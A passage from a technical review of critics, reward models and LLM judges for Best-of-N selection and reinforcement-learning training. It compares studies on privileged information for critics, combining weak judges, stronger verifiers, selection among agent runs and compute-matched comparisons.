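Giving the critic the correct answer raised the average score by 1.8 points, but most of this came from a 5.6-point gain on Bamboogle, which is only seven more correct answers out of 125. On HotpotQA, the source of the training questions, the policy did slightly better when the critic lacked the answer. When a larger critic with the correct answer trained the same policy, the Bamboogle score fell back to 40.8 while scores on the other three benchmarks rose, so differences of this size may be mostly noise.

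In the other two studies of training, a separate check or grader supplies the reward, and the critic mainly makes the updates less noisy. Both groups measured their critics by explained variance, the share of the variation in reward that the critic's predictions account for. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the critic does no better than always predicting the average reward.

Explained variance is only meaningful if the critic is predicting the actual reward. In one experiment, *Best Practice Critic Optimization* trained the critic on targets that contained its own earlier predictions. Explained variance quickly approached 1 because the critic was largely predicting its own output, while the policy's training remained unstable.

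*To Critic Or Not To Critic* trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 mathematics problems, using either a critic that received the reference answer and a worked solution or one that received only the policy's inputs. At the start of a response, the two critics explained almost the same share of the variance. The gap grew as the response continued, and at the last token it reached the 0.97 against 0.53 mentioned earlier (from a single training run).

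Yet the resulting policies stayed within 0.9 points of each other on validation problems at every batch size from 16 to 4,096 responses, and within 0.3 points on the average of five other mathematics benchmarks. This may be because the answer key helped the critic mainly at the end of a response, when the policy has already written its answer and the critic can check it against the key. The key apparently did little to help the critic predict whether an attempt would succeed from its opening lines, where the policy chooses its approach.

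Best-of-N selection among finished responses, by contrast, uses only the critic's value at the end of each response. The critic with the answer would probably win such a test by a wide margin, but that margin would have been a very poor predictor of the gain in training here.

The experiments in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* gave mixed results. The smallest used 1,460 problems that the policy could already solve some of the time, so a sound training method should bring accuracy on them close to 100%. Giving the critic the reference answers made the training reward rise faster. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a competition that was not in the training set, also rose faster, but it peaked earlier and then declined.

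The earlier decline is a sign of overfitting, but it doesn't mean the critic judged badly. On such a small set, a policy that learns faster also overfits sooner. The training method matters too, since a similar setting without the answers also declined markedly after its first peak.

With about 40,300 problems, the same information sped up learning, raised explained variance and improved accuracy on AIME 2025. Supplying official solutions also brought a modest improvement, even though only 7,300 of the problems had one.

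A third experiment used open-ended prompts, and a language model graded each response against a written rubric. Giving the critic that rubric raised its explained variance but did not improve the policy. The researchers suggest the task may have been too simple for a better critic to matter.

The two studies also differ in how much training relied on the critic. Both estimate the value of each token by blending the final reward with the critic's predictions at later tokens. For the first token of a long response, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* gave the final reward a weight of about 0.51 in its comparison of the two critics. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, the small experiment used a setting that makes this weight almost zero when the response is longer than about a thousand tokens, and the setting that later worked best makes it about 0.08. A more accurate critic should matter more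 when the final reward has less weight. Neither study tested this by giving and withholding the extra information at several weights.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* also trained agents to work in a computer terminal, with a critic that had the task's grading tests and the target state of the machine. Training with this critic beat a method with no critic by up to 5.9 points at the smaller batch sizes. The researchers didn't train a critic without the tests, so the lead may come from having a critic at all.

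### Measuring the effect on picking

None of these studies gives a full Best-of-N curve for the same judge, with and without the privileged information, on one frozen pool.

| Study | Same judge with and without the information | Same candidates both times | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Agreement, and choices between two responses |
| Zhang and Branson | Yes | Yes | Agreement on single decisions |
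| Hariri and colleagues | No, two different models | For scoring, but not for the two verifiers' picks | Area under the ROC curve |
| Dou and colleagues | No, retrained | No | Trained policies |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | On 20 attempts | Agreement and trained policies |
| *Best Practice Critic Optimization* | No, trained separately | No | Explained variance and trained policies |
| *To Critic Or Not To Critic* | No, trained separately | No | Explained variance and trained policies |

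The choices between two RewardBench responses come closest to a Best-of-N test of a judge with extra information, but the guidelines were general enough for a deployed judge to use. In the critic studies, each critic learned alongside its own policy, so a Best-of-N test would have to save both critics and have them score the same set of responses.

Existing data could fill much of the gap. Hariri and colleagues have released stored responses and verifier scores, so a researcher could have Qwen3.6 grade the same responses again with the reference answer added to its prompt. The difference between the two Best-of-N curves would show how much the reference helps that judge on those problems. For competition mathematics, the curve with the reference would probably lie close to coverage, because comparing two final answers is easy.

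The neuroscience data would be a harder test because an acceptable decision can differ from the expert's. They contain six agents' attempts at each of 206 subtasks, along with human ratings and the judges' ratings with and without the expert's solution. A researcher could take the attempt each judge rated highest, breaking ties at random, and look up its human rating. This would give a Best-of-6 comparison without rerunning any agent or judge.

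## What selection achieves with judges that can be deployed

When a judge has only the information available in deployment, the gap between its curve and the oracle curve measures how much of the policy's ability goes unused. In 2024, that gap was large and grew with N.

### The gap in 2024

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem. On 128 problems from MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Majority voting and reward models found few of the extra correct answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%, or about one more problem. At large N, the added coverage comes from problems the model almost never solves, so the judge has to find one correct answer among thousands of wrong ones.

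Brown and colleagues' programming results rely on the tests that grade the benchmark, so they are oracle curves for any developer who doesn't already have those tests. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, the share solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Their price comparison also depends on having the tests. Five attempts by a DeepSeek model solved more issues than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the price.

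Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied selection with incomplete tests. The judge was the original test suite of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and the gold score came from a much larger suite. As the accept-or-reject formula predicts, accuracy approached a ceiling set by false positives, which here are wrong programs that passed the original tests. Weaker models produced more false positives, so some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples.

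They then gave each accepted program a reward of 1 if it was correct and a penalty if it was wrong. The best number of attempts was often below 10, even though the scoring did not penalize extra attempts. With a penalty for wrong programs, more attempts on a single task either keep raising the expected reward or keep lowering it, depending on how often an accepted program is correct. The average across tasks can still rise and then fall, because easy tasks are settled early while hard ones keep producing false positives.

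Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 80% of programs accepted and 99% of those correct. On the other half, only 5% are accepted and 30% of those are correct. With a penalty of 1, the average reward peaks at 0.46 after three attempts and falls to 0.31 by fifty.

### Combining weak judges

Since then, researchers have narrowed the gap by combining many judges and by using judges much stronger than the policy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' method, Weaver, combines 33 open reward models and language-model judges, with up to 72 billion parameters each.

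The judges differ greatly in quality, so a plain average of their scores works poorly. Weights fitted to all the ground-truth labels improved on the plain average by up to 11.2 points, but fitting them to 1% of the labels lowered accuracy by about 20% on average. Weaver instead estimates each judge's reliability from how often the judges agree. It first converts every score to yes or no and drops the judges that seem uninformative.

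Agreement between judges can reveal how accurate each one is. Suppose half of all answers are correct and three judges make independent errors. Judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. If each judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers and does better than guessing, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%, respectively. Weaver solves a larger version of this problem, with separate error rates for right and wrong answers. It then uses Bayes' rule to turn the votes on each answer into a probability that the answer is correct.

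Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The captured shares are calculated from their averages, using the first answer in place of a random pick.

| What did the picking | Accuracy | Captured share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first answer) | 68.4% | 0% |
| Average of ten top reward models | 69.1% | 3% |
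| Majority vote | 72.2% | 16% |
| Top reward model on RewardBench | 72.7% | 18% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 82% |
| Oracle | 91.9% | 100% |

Majority voting left 19.7 points between accuracy and coverage, and Weaver left 4.2, so it closed nearly four fifths of that gap.

Weaver needs a few labels to estimate the overall share of correct answers. It uses labels for 1% of the questions, usually five to ten, which a developer could easily supply. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also explored grouping the questions by the observed ratio of correct to incorrect answers and fitting each group separately. That ratio requires the answer key for every question, so any result that relies on it would overstate what a deployed system could achieve.

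The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. Iyengar found many wrong answers that most judges accepted, and Weaver would count these shared errors as evidence that the judges are accurate. Saad-Falcon and colleagues likewise attribute the diminishing returns from extra judges to shared errors on hard questions.

### A stronger judge for the same answers

*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) held the candidates fixed and changed the judge. Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters wrote four answers to each problem. The judge was either the model that had written the answers or gpt-oss-120b, a much larger reasoning model. Both judges followed a structured procedure, quoting the facts each solution relied on and checking them one by one. The larger model also judged the answers in free-form text. The table gives accuracy, with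 the captured share in brackets.

| What did the picking | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 85.1% (0%) | 51.6% (0%) | 20.5% (0%) |
| The policy, structured | 85.1% (0%) | 54.1% (15%) | 21.8% (6%) |
| Majority vote | 88.5% (36%) | 56.4% (28%) | 24.0% (16%) |
| gpt-oss-120b, structured | 93.5% (89%) | 62.3% (62%) | 27.5% (33%) |
| gpt-oss-120b, free-form | 94.1% (96%) | 66.0% (84%) | 36.7% (76%) |
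| Oracle | 94.5% (100%) | 68.8% (100%) | 41.8% (100%) |

A judge should overrule a majority vote only when its verdict is stronger evidence than the vote. On the GSM8K development problems, an answer with three of the four votes was correct 77.8% of the time, and an answer with one vote was correct 9.7% of the time. By Bayes' rule, overturning a three-to-one vote makes sense only if the judge is more than 32 times as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one. This ratio, t/f in the theory section, was 1.6 for the policies judging their own GSM8K answers and 47.5 for gpt-oss-120b.

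These results don't refute the 2024 finding, because picking from four answers is much easier than finding one correct answer among 10,000. The larger model may also have solved the problems itself and picked the matching answer. Half of the problems were altered versions that it had answered correctly when the researchers built the test. The free-form judge's lead over voting was similar on the unaltered half, but Agrawal and colleagues did not measure how well gpt-oss-120b solves the problems alone.

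Self-judgement can work better when the policy is a reasoning model. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Process Evaluators* (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model pick from eight of its own answers. This raised accuracy from 50.0% to 73.3% on the AIME 2024 competition, where the oracle reached 83.3%, but only from 85.5% to 88.0% on the easier AMC 2023. These gains are over a single answer, which is easier to beat than a vote.

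### Choosing among finished agent runs

An agent's run is far longer than an answer, and most of its details have no bearing on whether it succeeded. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2026) therefore condenses each run of a desktop computer agent before judging it. For every action, a model compares the screenshots before and after, with a close-up of the area around each click, and notes what changed. It can notice, for example, that a click on the Save button had no effect. The judge reads the notes for all the runs in one prompt and picks a run.

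They tested the method on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work, with ten GPT-5 runs per task. The average run succeeded 62.6% of the time, and the judge's picks succeeded 69.9% of the time. On the 159 tasks where some runs succeeded and others failed, the judge picked a successful run 78.4% of the time. The published figures imply that a random pick would have succeeded on about 62% of those tasks, so the judge captured only about 43% of the possible gain over random picking.

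Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also inspected the judge's 35 failures by hand and considered most of those picks acceptable, which would raise its score from 78.4% to 92.8%. OSWorld's grading scripts do reject some valid solutions, but this check could only raise the score because nobody looked for bad picks that the scripts had passed.

Higher coverage didn't guarantee better picks. With one run from each of four models, coverage was 80.5% and the judge's picks succeeded 68.4% of the time. With four runs from Claude Opus 4.5 alone, coverage was 74.5%, but the picks succeeded 69.9% of the time.

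The gains are modest on software repair too. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* had a judge choose among three runs per task on SWE-bench Verified. The average run solved 76.1% of tasks, the judge's picks 78.2% and the oracle's 84.4%, a captured share of 25%. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) points out that this kind of selection, unlike turn-level selection, can't guide a run while it is under way.

### A critic trained on real use

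Benchmarks use tests to label each run, but ordinary use of a coding agent rarely shows clearly whether the agent succeeded. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, collected about 152,000 pieces of work that an agent had done for real users. They could measure how much of the agent's code survived in the final version of the project for only 4% of them. To learn from the rest, they had a language model mark each piece for 24 features, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated user. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to predict both the features and the survival of the code.

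The test used eight runs on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. The results below cover only the 148 tasks where some runs succeeded and others failed.

| Critic's training data | Success, best of 8 | Captured share |
|---|---|---|
| None (random pick) | 57.9% | 0% |
| Benchmark runs only | 45.6% | −29% |
| Benchmark runs and code survival | 63.6% | 14% |
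| The same, plus the 24 features | 73.8% | 38% |
| Oracle | 100% | 100% |

On the other 352 tasks, all eight runs had the same outcome, so no critic could have changed the result. The headline gain of 15.9 points is therefore a gain of about 4.7 points over the whole benchmark (15.9 × 148/500). A developer who forecast from the headline number would expect more than three times the real improvement. The captured share stays at 38%, because leaving out the other tasks inflates the critic's gain and the oracle's gain by the same factor.

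The restriction also makes raw gains hard to compare between agents. A more reliable agent fails on fewer tasks, so selection may affect fewer of them. The same gain on mixed tasks would then raise its overall success rate by less.

Mixing two models' runs may also have helped the critic, because it could identify runs from the more successful model. When it chose among four runs by a single model, it beat a random pick by 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus, gains small enough to be due to chance. The version without the 24 features gained 7.0 points on Sonnet's runs but did 8.1 points worse than random on Opus's, so it had probably learned patterns specific to some models.

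The area under the ROC curve would not have revealed these differences. It was 0.62 for both the best critic and the version without the features. A third critic, trained to predict the exact fraction of surviving code, had the same area, but its picks succeeded only 45.6% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also tried accepting the first run that scored above 0.5. With the best critic, this took 1.35 runs on average and gained 17.7 points, slightly more than choosing from all eight. Even the critic trained only on benchmark runs gained 12.9 points, although its top-scored runs were worse than randomly chosen ones. That critic could apparently reject many bad runs but gave its highest scores to other bad ones, which hurts Best-of-N more than it hurts a cut-off.

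### Spending more computation on each judgement

A conventional reward model returns the same score every time, so running it again adds no information. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge from DeepSeek that can give a different score on each run. The judge writes a set of principles suited to the question, criticizes the responses by those principles and scores each response from 1 to 10. The system repeats this several times with the responses in a different order and adds up the scores. With eight repetitions the totals run from 8 to 80, which leaves fewer ties. A second model can discard critiques that look unreliable before the scores are added. With enough repetitions, the 27-billion-parameter judge could outperform versions with up to 671 billion parameters.

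*LLM-as-a-Verifier* gets finer scores from a single run by averaging grades weighted by their probabilities, as Hariri and colleagues did. On pairs of agent runs, using 20 grades in this way raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. In a separate test, 16 repetitions raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%. The method also needs fewer comparisons to find a winner. It first compares each candidate with two others, then compares every candidate with only the few leaders. With 20 candidates and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair.

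In the reasoning-model study, the judges use the extra computation to check every step of a solution separately, check the solution as a whole, and average the two results. When these judges chose from eight answers, they beat conventional reward models choosing from 64 by 4.30 to 6.63 points, with a roughly comparable amount of computation. The conventional models' results had stopped improving or begun to get worse as candidates were added, so most of their extra candidates were wasted.

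Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, vary the number of candidates and the number of scores per candidate separately. Their judge reads each response once, then a small network draws any number of random scores for it, and the final score is the average. Going from one draw to 32 raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 56.5% to 65.6% for one version and from 64.4% to 65.7% for another. Part of this gain comes from averaging out noise that the method itself introduced. ArmoRM, a conventional reward model trained on the same data as the first version, reached 66.5% with a single fixed score per response, although the diffusion model did better on average across the study's benchmarks.

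### Comparing judges at equal total cost

A judge that looks better at every N can still be the worse purchase. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, show this with a judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. If S is the number of solutions, V the number of verdicts on each, and λ the length of a verdict relative to a solution, the total cost is proportional to

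S × (1 + λV)

Majority voting uses no verdicts, so its compute is S. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B wrote solutions to 128 MATH problems, and a version of the same model trained as a judge could write verdicts up to twice as long as a solution (λ = 2). With 32 verdicts per solution, each judged solution takes as much compute as 65 solutions without a judge.

At equal N, the judge was much more accurate than majority voting, and it matched voting's accuracy with a quarter as many solutions. But generating and judging four solutions took 260 units of computation, while generating the 16 that voting needed took 16. The researchers also tested settings with fewer verdicts per solution, which require less computation, but the judge still needed about eight times as much as voting to reach the same accuracy.

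The ranking reversed again at large budgets. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions. With 128 times as much computation, the judge eventually beat voting's best result by 3.8%, or about five more problems solved out of 128. When the budget is large enough to make the judge worthwhile, Singhi and colleagues recommend increasing the number of solutions faster than the number of verdicts.

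Whether a judge is worth using therefore depends on what else the same computation could achieve. The reasoning-model judges did better with similar computation because the alternative was to give more candidates to conventional judges that no longer benefited from them. Agrawal and colleagues' free-form judge increased the number of tokens by 21% to 69%, but they did not test voting over eight answers, so it is unclear whether that would have been a better use of the extra computation.

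For agents, the budget also limits how long each run can last. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues divided a fixed number of steps among several runs, a single long run was best at small budgets because shorter runs ended before finishing the task. At a budget of 1,000 steps, ten runs were best and beat a single agent by 6.38 points. Each run cost about 72 cents, so ten runs cost over seven dollars per task, while choosing among them cost three cents.

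A judge that only outputs a score avoids most of this computation. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) notes that this leaves more of the compute budget for generating further solutions. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), two judges with 19 million parameters each saved more compute than they used, because they allowed the system to generate far less text.

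Weaver's published figures imply that running all 33 judges takes roughly 35 times as much computation as writing the 100 answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a single judge with about 400 million parameters to imitate the 33 judges' combined scores. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and added 0.57% to the computation used to generate the answers. They trained it on 80% of each benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest, so a developer with a different kind of question would probably have to run the 33 judges again to train a new small judge.
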